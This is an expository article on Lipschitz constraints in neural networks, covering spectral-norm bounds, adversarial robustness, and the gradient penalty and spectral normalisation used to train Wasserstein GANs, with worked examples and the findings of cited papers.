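# Lipschitz constraints on neural networks and the theory of why they work

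## What a Lipschitz constraint is and what it is said to do

A Lipschitz constraint on a neural network limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down an early form of this condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, and about ten years later used it to say when a differential equation has exactly one solution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with such constraints, covers this history.

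A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers (the weights), adds a vector, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much a small change in the input can change the trained network's output. Around 2017 and 2018, several research groups began to impose such a limit, and they reported networks that were harder to fool, more accurate on new data and easier to train. Some of these effects have been explained better than others.

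### Adversarial examples and the generalisation gap

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Over 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. Random noise does much less harm. On images of handwritten digits, the adversarial changes caused every digit to be misclassified, while random noise about sixteen times as large left about half of them correctly classified.

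*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs, not because networks are extremely nonlinear, as was commonly guessed. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every input shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many. An attack based on this needs only one gradient calculation. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph, with a shift no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. With a larger shift, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

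The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the data it trained on. A network that has merely memorised its training examples has a large gap, but a small gap doesn't prove that a network is good. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier that got 6.7% of its training digits and 7.4% of its test digits wrong, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Their network with two hidden layers got 0% and 1.64% wrong, so its gap was more than twice as large, but its test error was less than a quarter of the linear classifier's. Any method that restrains a network can shrink the gap by making the network worse on its training data, so the gap has to be considered together with the test error.

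### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The double bars denote length, and "sup" is the least upper bound of the ratio. If the constant is 3, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. A function whose constant is at most $K$ is called $K$-Lipschitz. Most researchers aim for 1-Lipschitz networks, because multiplying such a network's output by $K$ makes it $K$-Lipschitz.

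For a smooth function with a single output, the constant equals the length of the largest gradient with respect to the input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_x\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

The argument has two halves. The gradient's length at a point is the limit of output-to-input ratios over shorter and shorter steps in the steepest direction, so it can never exceed the constant. In the other direction, the change in output between two points is the accumulated slope along the straight line that joins them, and no slope on that line exceeds the largest gradient. This second half needs the whole line to lie inside the set of allowed inputs, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the equality for convex sets of inputs. (For a function with several outputs, the matrix of all its partial derivatives takes the gradient's place.)

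Many networks are not smooth. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from it divides the input space into regions and is linear in each, so each region has one fixed gradient. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) states that the Lipschitz constant of such a network is the largest gradient length in any region.

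A *global* constant applies to every pair of inputs, while a *local* constant applies only to inputs near a given point or within one region and can be much smaller. The distinction matters because real data occupy a small part of the input space, and a network's output may change slowly there but quickly elsewhere.

The constant also depends on how one measures distance. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$ has constant 5 under ordinary Euclidean length (the 2-norm), because 5 is the length of the vector $(3,4)$. The infinity-norm measures the size of a change by the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. Increasing both coordinates by 1 is then a change of size 1 and increases the output by 7, so the constant is 7. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. A change of size 1 then affects the output most when it is entirely in $x_2$, so the constant is 4.

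The choice of norm matters for images. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers. Changing each of them by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in the infinity-norm but about 0.55 in the 2-norm, so a guarantee against all changes up to 0.5 in the 2-norm would not cover it. When no norm is named, "Lipschitz constant" usually means the constant for the 2-norm.

### Spectral norms and the product bound

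A network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers, so no algorithm can do it in reasonable time on all such networks if P and NP differ, as is conjectured. Approximating the local constant is also hard. For the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, under a similar assumption, that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation. Researchers therefore work with upper bounds, nearly all of which start from single layers.

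For a single layer the calculation is easy. The layer sends $x$ to $Wx+b$, and when one subtracts two outputs the vector $b$ cancels. What remains is how much the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, and that is its spectral norm:

$$\sigma(W)=\max_{h\neq 0}\frac{\|Wh\|_2}{\|h\|_2}.$$

The spectral norm of $W$ is its largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. The infinity-norm of $W$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and the 1-norm is the largest such sum in any column. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) use these two norms to constrain networks in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*.

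To get from layers to networks, suppose that $g$ follows $f$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\|\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The constant of a composition is therefore at most the product of the constants. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its own constant is 1 and it drops out of the product. For a network with $L$ weight matrices this leaves

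$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_L),$$

the product bound. Some architectures add a block's input back to its output (a residual connection). Constants of sums add, so the factor for such a block is at most 1 plus the product for the layers inside it.

A two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs shows how the bound behaves. Let $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with

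$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6. The input $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$ after the first layer and $(3,2)$ after the second. The input $(2,1)$ ends at $(6,2)$, so a step of length 1 from $(1,1)$ moves the output by 3. The input $(1,2)$ ends at $(3,4)$, so a step of the same length in that direction moves the output by 2. No step of length 1 moves the output by more than 3, so the true constant is 3, half the bound. The bound is loose because the first layer stretches the first coordinate most and the second layer stretches the second coordinate most, so no direction is stretched by the maximum factor in both layers. If $W_2$ instead doubled the first coordinate and left the second alone, the true constant would be 6 and the bound would be exact.

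The local constant in the original example varies by region. It is 0 where both inputs are negative, because ReLU sends everything there to zero. It is 2 where only $x_2$ is positive and 3 wherever $x_1$ is positive.

Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm lowers the product bound to 1. The network then maps positive inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1/2,\,x_2/3)$, and its true Lipschitz constant is one half, which is half the bound. In deep networks this gap can be far larger.

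### Four ways to impose a constraint

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and the simplest constraints add a term to it. A gradient penalty is a term that grows when the gradient of the network with respect to its input has the wrong length at sampled points. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). The penalty applies only at the sampled points, so it gives no guarantee about the rest of the input space.

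Other methods act on the weights, which do not depend on any sample. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add a penalty on each layer's spectral norm. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead divide each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm at every training step.

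One can also penalise weight matrices for departing from orthogonality, as *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) does. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space without stretching it, so all its singular values are 1. The penalty pulls the weight matrices towards orthogonality but may not make them exactly orthogonal.

The strictest approach is to build layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any parameter values. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) does this by using orthogonal weights and replacing ReLU with a nonlinear function that sorts small groups of numbers. Orthogonal weights don't shrink the gradient on its way back through the network, and neither does sorting, because it only rearranges the numbers.

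### Three promised benefits and a fourth

Calling a Lipschitz-constrained network "robust" can mean two things, one of which is that there is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the network's answer. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so the answer cannot change until the input has moved far enough for the runner-up to overtake the winner. For a given gap between their scores, the Lipschitz constant determines a minimum for that distance.

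The other property is resistance to actual attacks, which is measured by attacking the network. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered inputs as well as clean ones, is the standard example. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on their digit classifier, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large gain, but it does not prove that the network will resist the next attack. Brau and colleagues argue that the two properties are logically independent, and they are surely right. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for how far an input is from a change of answer, but if that distance is tiny, the formula guarantees resistance only to tiny changes.

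Lipschitz constraints are also said to improve accuracy on new data, but the argument for this is looser. Yoshida and Miyato hypothesise that high sensitivity to small changes in the input harms performance. Gouk and colleagues appeal to the intuition that functions which vary slowly are simpler and so generalise better. There is also some theoretical support, since the product of spectral norms appears in several proved upper bounds on the generalisation gap. But a large upper bound does not imply a large gap, and Gouk and colleagues report speculation by Neyshabur and others that Lipschitz continuity alone is not enough to guarantee generalisation.

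The fourth benefit, steadier training, was observed in practice, mostly in work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The word "adversarial" in this name is unrelated to adversarial examples. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. This training often fails. Miyato and colleagues explain that if the discriminator learns to separate real from artificial images perfectly, its gradient with respect to its input becomes zero, so the generator gets no information about how to improve and its training stops. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant looked like a remedy. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) listed improved stability as one of the two main benefits of its method, and Gulrajani and colleagues reported stable training for many architectures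 with almost no tuning.

Each benefit needs a different kind of evidence. A theorem can prove the guarantee, but tests of resistance to attack are only as good as the strongest attack tried. Accuracy and stability need controlled experiments. A gain in such an experiment does not by itself show that the smaller Lipschitz constant caused it, because the methods above also change other things, such as the size of the weights and the effective learning rate.

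### The claim that practice ran ahead of theory

Luo (2025) argues in a University of Galway doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, that earlier research concentrated on empirical methods of regularisation (restraining a network during training), "leaving the underlying principles less explored". Luo cites four works in support, by Arjovsky et al., Cisse et al., Miyato et al. and Anil et al.

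The description fits the four papers unevenly, and it suits Miyato and colleagues best. They derive the product bound and analyse how their normalisation changes the training gradient, but their case for steadier training rests on image-generation experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues chose a Lipschitz limit because the distance they wanted to minimise between real and generated data equals, by a theorem, a maximum taken over 1-Lipschitz functions. Cisse and colleagues prove that an attacker who may move each input by $\epsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the network's Lipschitz constant times that of the loss function. Anil and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network keeps every spectral norm at or below 1 and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it is a linear function, so it cannot represent even the absolute value function. They also prove that their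 sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Work with theorems like these is hard to call merely empirical, though none of them explains why a constrained network should be more accurate on new data.

The theory of robustness also came before the methods. In the 2013 work that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues wrote down the product rule and computed an upper bound for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Their product is roughly 790,000, so large that it rules out almost nothing. They noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, but "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". They did not work out how small the bounds must be, which depends on how far apart the network's scores lie. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, guessing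 that this "might help improve" accuracy on new data, but, as Cisse and colleagues later pointed out, they offered neither an algorithm nor an experiment.

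## The gradient penalty in generative adversarial networks

Researchers introduced the gradient penalty to GAN training in 2017 to make one of the two networks estimate a distance between probability distributions, and it made GANs much easier to train. Later work found that the network estimates this distance badly, and that the penalty also helps GANs that don't estimate such a distance.

### The Wasserstein distance and the critic

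A generator turns random numbers into images, so it defines a probability distribution over images. Training should bring that distribution close to the distribution of real images, which requires a measure of closeness. In the original GAN, if the discriminator is always optimal, training the generator reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues show the problem with this measure in a small example. The real data lie along a vertical line segment in the plane, and the generator produces points on a parallel segment at horizontal distance $\theta$. Whenever $\theta$ is not zero, the segments don't overlap and the divergence is $\log 2$, however close they are. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is therefore zero, so gradient descent can't move the segments together.

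The Wasserstein distance (also known as the earth mover's distance) behaves better. Think of one distribution as a heap of earth that somebody has to reshape into the other, where moving a unit of earth costs as much as the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(P_r,P_g)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here $P_r$ is the distribution of real data, $P_g$ is the distribution of generated data, and $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for matching the two. In the example with two segments, the distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

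Nobody can search through all plans for real images. A theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, replaces the search over plans with a search over functions:

$$W(P_r,P_g)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_g}[f(y)].$$

The easier half of the theorem is an upper bound. For any plan $\gamma$ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$, the difference between the two averages of $f$ equals the average of $f(x)-f(y)$ over matched pairs, which is at most the average of $\|x-y\|$. The difference therefore cannot exceed the smallest average distance over all plans, which is the Wasserstein distance. The harder half proves that the best 1-Lipschitz function reaches this bound. Without the Lipschitz limit, one could make the difference arbitrarily large by multiplying $f$ by a large constant. If the limit is $K$ instead of 1, the formula gives $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

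A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) uses a neural network as $f$. Arjovsky and colleagues call this network the critic because, unlike an ordinary discriminator, it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Training alternates between updating the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images and updating the generator to raise the scores of its images. If the critic were the best possible 1-Lipschitz function, the generator's update would follow the exact gradient of the Wasserstein distance. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore update the critic five times for each generator update.

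### From weight clipping to the gradient penalty

The critic has to be Lipschitz, and Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this by weight clipping, which resets any weight outside the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end after every update. Bounding the weights bounds the critic's Lipschitz constant, but the constant's value is unknown, so the critic estimates the distance only up to an unknown factor. They call weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide interval makes the critic train slowly because the weights take a long time to reach its ends, while a narrow one can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and they invited others to improve on it.

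Gulrajani, Arjovsky and colleagues showed how weight clipping fails. They held the generator fixed and trained critics to convergence on several toy distributions. The clipped critics learned functions much simpler than the optimal ones, and their weights piled up at the two ends of the allowed interval. In a 12-layer critic clipped at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially as it propagated back through the layers.

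Their replacement starts from a property of the best critic. Suppose the cheapest plan matches a generated point $y$ with a real point $x$. The best critic must then rise by exactly $\|x-y\|$ between them. Its slope can never exceed 1, so it must equal 1 along the whole straight line from $y$ to $x$. The gradient penalty asks for this slope directly. For each critic update the method takes a real image $x$, a generated image $\tilde{x}$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two images:

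$$\hat{x}=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}.$$

It then computes the gradient of the critic $D$ at the mixed image, and the critic's loss for this pair is

$$D(\tilde{x})-D(x)+\lambda\,\big(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\|_2-1\big)^2,\qquad \lambda=10.$$

The penalty adds 2.5 to the loss for a gradient of length 1.5 or 0.5. Gulrajani and colleagues penalised short gradients as well as long ones because this did slightly better in limited early trials. They also removed batch normalisation from the critic because it rescales each layer's values using the whole batch of images. This would make each image's score depend on the others, but the penalty treats each image separately.

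The theorem does not fully justify the method, because it applies to pairs matched by the optimal transport plan, while the training procedure pairs real and generated images at random. Gulrajani and colleagues present the points interpolated between these random pairs as a workable substitute for enforcing the constraint everywhere, which they could not do.

The gradient penalty worked very well. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" tested it on 200 random GAN designs that varied in depth, width, nonlinear function and normalisation. Each design was trained on small ImageNet photographs, once with the standard GAN loss and once with the new method. The results were compared by Inception score, which uses an image classifier to judge generated pictures and is higher when the pictures are recognisable and varied.

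| Inception score required | Designs that reached it, standard GAN | Designs that reached it, WGAN with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 198 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Gulrajani and colleagues warn that they chose the designs in the table to show where their method succeeds, so the table isn't a fair sample of all useful designs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reached a score of 7.86 without using the class labels; the previous best was 7.72. With the same design, though, their images were only about as good as those of a standard GAN. The record came from a larger network that the penalty allowed them to train, so the penalty's advantage was mostly that it made training more reliable.

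### Does the critic measure the distance?

If the Wasserstein distance explains this success, the critic should estimate it reasonably well. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the exact distance between them, 41.21, by linear programming. Then they trained a critic on these sets with the gradient penalty, as in GAN training, for 300,000 steps on batches of 64. They divided the critic's estimate by the steepest gradient they had found, to allow for critics that exceeded the limit of 1. The result was roughly ten times too small, and changing the penalty's weight, the batch size, the learning rate or the network did not fix it. The task is harder in real GAN training, where the critic typically gets ten steps or fewer before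 the generator changes.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that a more accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance can give worse images. They compared a model trained with the gradient penalty to one trained with the c-transform, a method that estimates the distance between batches of images very closely. The gradient-penalty model produced realistic-looking faces, while the c-transform model produced blurred ones.

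"Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)" gives two explanations for why a more accurate critic might not help. The first is that the distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions they are drawn from. For a simple 20-dimensional Gaussian, the paper extrapolates that an estimate accurate to 0.1 would need more than $10^{20}$ samples. In an experiment with face photographs, the Wasserstein distance between random batches of real faces and a batch that repeated the average face was 47.91 on average, and a batch of other real faces was further away. A generator that minimised this distance would therefore do better by producing one blurry average than by producing perfect faces. The second explanation is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a slightly altered copy of a photograph can be further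 from the original than an unrelated picture is. On this view, a more accurate critic would only have steered the generator towards the wrong target.

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev ran a broader test in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022). Such critics are hard to check because the true distance is known for very few pairs of distributions. They therefore used 1-Lipschitz functions to build pairs of continuous distributions for which the distance, its gradient and the optimal transport plan are known exactly. They used these pairs to evaluate the main methods of training a critic, including the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, in spaces as large as that of 64 by 64 pixel images of faces.

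In *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, Elnekave and Weiss (2025) respond to this criticism and answer the title's question with a qualified yes. They limit the generator to a fixed list of $M$ random inputs, so it can produce at most $M$ images. This lets them compute the exact Wasserstein distance to a training set of $N$ images and prove what the best generator would do. If $M=N$, it copies the training set. If $M<N$, each of its images is a blend of at least $N/M$ training images and is usually blurry. For reference, they also wrote an algorithm that minimises the distance directly.

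They first trained such a generator on 70,000 photographs of faces, using FastGAN, an established design. With $M=N=70{,}000$ it produced sharp new faces and copied none of the training images, so it was far from the minimum. With $M=10{,}000$ the direct algorithm reached a distance of about 7,690 but produced blurred faces, while FastGAN produced sharp faces at a distance of about 18,200. So far, their results agree with those of Stanczuk and colleagues.

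Successful GANs nearly always use convolutional critics, which process an image through small overlapping windows. Elnekave and Weiss then replaced the convolutional critic with a fully connected one, in which every unit depends on the whole image, and trained it with the gradient penalty on three sets of 1,000 simple images. The GAN now came close to minimising the distance. With $M=64$, its images were blurred, like those of the direct algorithm, and the distance was almost as low. With $M=N$, it reproduced the training images, although the generator has no direct access to them and receives only the critic's gradients.

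A short proof explains the difference. If a convolutional critic scores each patch of an image and averages the scores, its average over all images equals its average over all patches. The critic can therefore only compare the collection of real patches with the collection of generated ones, and training the WGAN minimises the Wasserstein distance between them. If the critic instead combines its patch scores with separate weights for each position, training provably minimises an upper bound on the patch distance at every position. To check this, patch distances were measured on the large face models, using an approximation because the exact calculation required too much computation. The distances were between 0.033 and 0.058 for different versions of two GAN designs, compared with 0.099 for the blurred images of the direct algorithm and 0.181 for photographs from ImageNet.

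This is a good explanation of what a convolutional WGAN learns, and I find no conflict between it and the blurry faces that Stanczuk and colleagues report, since they object to distances between whole images. It also helps explain their tenfold underestimate, because a critic that can represent only some of the 1-Lipschitz functions maximizes over a smaller set, which can only lower its estimate. It doesn't explain their result for a WGAN trained on a cluster pattern in the plane, where there are no patches and the true distance at the end was 6.92 times the critic's estimate. Elnekave and Weiss show that a GAN can reduce the distance, which does not require the critic to measure it accurately. Their proofs also assume simplified critics with small windows and no padding at the image borders, and their exact measurements need a generator with a finite list of outputs.

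### The same penalty with other losses

The gradient penalty might help for a reason unrelated to whatever distance a WGAN minimises. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues tested this in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) by using the penalty in a GAN with a different loss.

Fedus and colleagues started from a confusion over what a standard GAN is. In the version theorists analyse, the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the generator's image being real. This loss is nearly flat when the discriminator is confident that the image is fake. In practice nearly everyone used the "non-saturating" loss $-\log D$, which is steep there. Fedus and colleagues trained a GAN with this loss on the parallel lines problem and found that the generator did reach the data, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives it no useful gradient.

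They then added the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues to the non-saturating GAN, where the Wasserstein argument does not justify it. On artificial data, averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting, the penalty made training more stable and brought the generator closer to the true distribution. They also trained each model on three image collections with 27 combinations of settings. The penalty made the results less sensitive to the settings and improved the best ones. With one discriminator update per generator update, the penalised model performed about as well as the WGAN did with five. However, each penalised version still suffered mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, on one of the three collections, and the WGAN scored better on one measure of quality on two of them.

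The experiment separates the penalty from the Wasserstein loss, and most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. Stanczuk and colleagues ran a similar small test. They used Anil and colleagues' sorting design to build discriminators that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, and trained them on the cluster pattern. Both the Wasserstein GAN and the ordinary GAN did better with these discriminators.

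*Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas, 2019) explains the penalty in a way that would apply to any of these losses. It treats the discriminator as a classifier that separates real data from generated data. The margin here is the distance in input space from a data point to the boundary between the classes, though elsewhere the word means a gap between scores. Limiting the gradient keeps the boundary at a distance for the same reason that a Lipschitz constraint guarantees robustness. Training that raises scores while holding the gradient down therefore pushes the boundary away from the data. The paper tests this on two spirals of points, one 1.5 times the size of the other. A classifier without a penalty had an average margin of 0.24 to 0.27, depending on the norm used to measure it. Pushing the 2-norm of the gradient towards 1 raised the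 margin to between 0.62 and 0.75, and penalising only gradients longer than 1 raised it to between 0.37 and 0.53.

The result supports the claim that gradient penalties enlarge margins, but it comes from one toy dataset, and a large margin does not by itself show that a GAN will train steadily. That depends on how the two networks affect each other during training.

### A GAN with two parameters

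Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed the smallest GAN they could think of. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator places all its output at a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is the straight line $D(x)=\psi x$. Each network has one parameter, and $|\psi|$ is the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. The objective is

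$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),$$

which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The function $f$ depends on the kind of GAN, and $f(t)=t$ gives the Wasserstein loss. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator has matched the data and the discriminator is flat.

With $f(t)=t$, no constraint and a learning rate $h$, one step of simultaneous gradient descent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\psi,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi+h\theta.$$

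If training starts at $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$, the discriminator's slope grows and drives $\theta$ towards 0. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so $\theta$ overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. With infinitely small steps, $(\theta,\psi)$ circles the equilibrium forever. With steps of finite size $h$, it spirals outwards, because each step multiplies $\theta^2+\psi^2$ by $1+h^2$. At $h=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

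In general, the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of the update direction at the equilibrium describe the motion near it. The real part of each eigenvalue gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. For this GAN the eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)\,i$, so there is rotation and no decay, whatever $f$ is.

The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues becomes $\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$, with strength $\gamma$. Near the equilibrium, $\psi$ is almost 0, and the penalty pushes it away from 0 with a force of about $\gamma$. With learning rate $h$, each step therefore changes $\psi$ by roughly $h\gamma$, no matter how close the equilibrium is. Because the steps don't shrink, $\psi$ can't settle at 0, and Mescheder and colleagues conclude that training does not converge. They prove the same for the original WGAN. Both results assume a fixed learning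 rate and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, as is usual in practice. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that training might behave differently if the critic were kept exactly optimal.

This failure comes from an assumption in the theorem behind the penalty. The proof that the best critic has slope 1 assumes that the optimal transport plan never matches a point with itself. Once the generator reproduces the data exactly, the plan matches every point with itself, so the theorem no longer justifies a slope of 1, and a target that was right while the generator differed from the data becomes wrong.

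The remedy is to aim for a gradient of zero. In the example the penalty becomes $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, the discriminator's step becomes $\psi\leftarrow\psi+h(\theta-\gamma\psi)$, and the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2+\gamma\lambda+f'(0)^2=0$:

$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for any positive $\gamma$, so training converges if the learning rate is small enough. With $f(t)=t$, $\gamma=1$ and $h=0.1$, the run that drifted outwards by 64% is now at less than 1% of its starting distance after 100 steps. At $\gamma=2$ the square root in the eigenvalues is zero, so the rotation disappears.

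### What practice kept

Mescheder and colleagues extended this to full networks with two simple penalties. The one they call $R_1$ is the average squared length of the discriminator's gradient at real images:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2.$$

$R_2$ is the same average over generated images. They prove that with either penalty, gradient descent converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and it does not cover training that starts far from the equilibrium.

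The theorem matters most for data like photographs, which probably occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that unpenalised GANs converge locally when the data spread through the whole space. On a thin sheet, nothing in the ordinary loss flattens the discriminator in the directions that lead off the sheet, so it can keep pushing a perfect generator away from the data. A zero-centred penalty removes that push. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains the oscillation in the same way and proposes another zero-centred penalty with the same convergence guarantee. It also argues that the penalty evens out the discriminator's gradients across the data, whereas an ordinary discriminator concentrates on regions where real and generated samples are already close.

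In experiments on two-dimensional data, Mescheder and colleagues found that $R_1$ and $R_2$ performed only slightly better than no penalty or the WGAN penalty. On images, the difference from unpenalised training was larger, since unpenalised training quickly collapsed. With $R_1$ they trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They had no reliable way to detect non-convergence on such data, so their evidence is that training did not collapse and the samples looked good. They acknowledge that the WGAN penalty had worked in practice despite their negative result, but do not explain why.

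$R_1$ does not require a Wasserstein loss or mixed images, and it does not push the gradient norm toward 1. It is also weaker than the Lipschitz constraint that duality requires, because it penalizes the gradient only at real images, so the discriminator can be steep elsewhere.

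## Spectral normalisation and its later explanations

Miyato and colleagues' spectral normalisation constrains the discriminator's weights instead of adding a penalty at sampled points. GAN researchers adopted it widely, but in a version that does not keep the discriminator's Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

### One round of power iteration

Computing the largest singular value of every weight matrix exactly at each training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates it cheaply. The method stores a vector $u$ for each weight matrix $W$, random at first, and at every training step it carries out one round of

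$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|_2},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|_2},\qquad \sigma(W)\approx u^{\top}Wv.$$

The network then runs with $\bar W=W/\sigma(W)$ in place of $W$, while the optimiser goes on updating $W$ itself.

Each round multiplies $u$ by $W^{\top}$ and then by $W$, which scales every singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 and a starting vector halfway between the two directions, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Power iteration from a random start usually needs several rounds, but one training step changes $W$ only slightly, so the $u$ from the previous step is already nearly right. Miyato and colleagues found that one round per step was enough.

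The estimate cannot exceed the true spectral norm, because $v$ has length 1, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. In a discriminator trained on CIFAR-10, the norms of most layers stayed within 0.05 of 1, but two were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Such errors do little harm in image generation, but they matter for proofs of robustness.

Because the optimiser updates $W$ and not $\bar W$, the gradient has to pass through the division. Let $h$ be the layer's input and $\delta$ the gradient of the training objective $V$ with respect to the layer's output. Without normalisation, the gradient for $W$ is the average of $\delta h^{\top}$ over the batch. With normalisation it becomes

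$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial W}=\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\delta h^{\top}]-\lambda\,uv^{\top}\Big),\qquad \lambda=\mathbb{E}[\delta^{\top}\bar W h].$$

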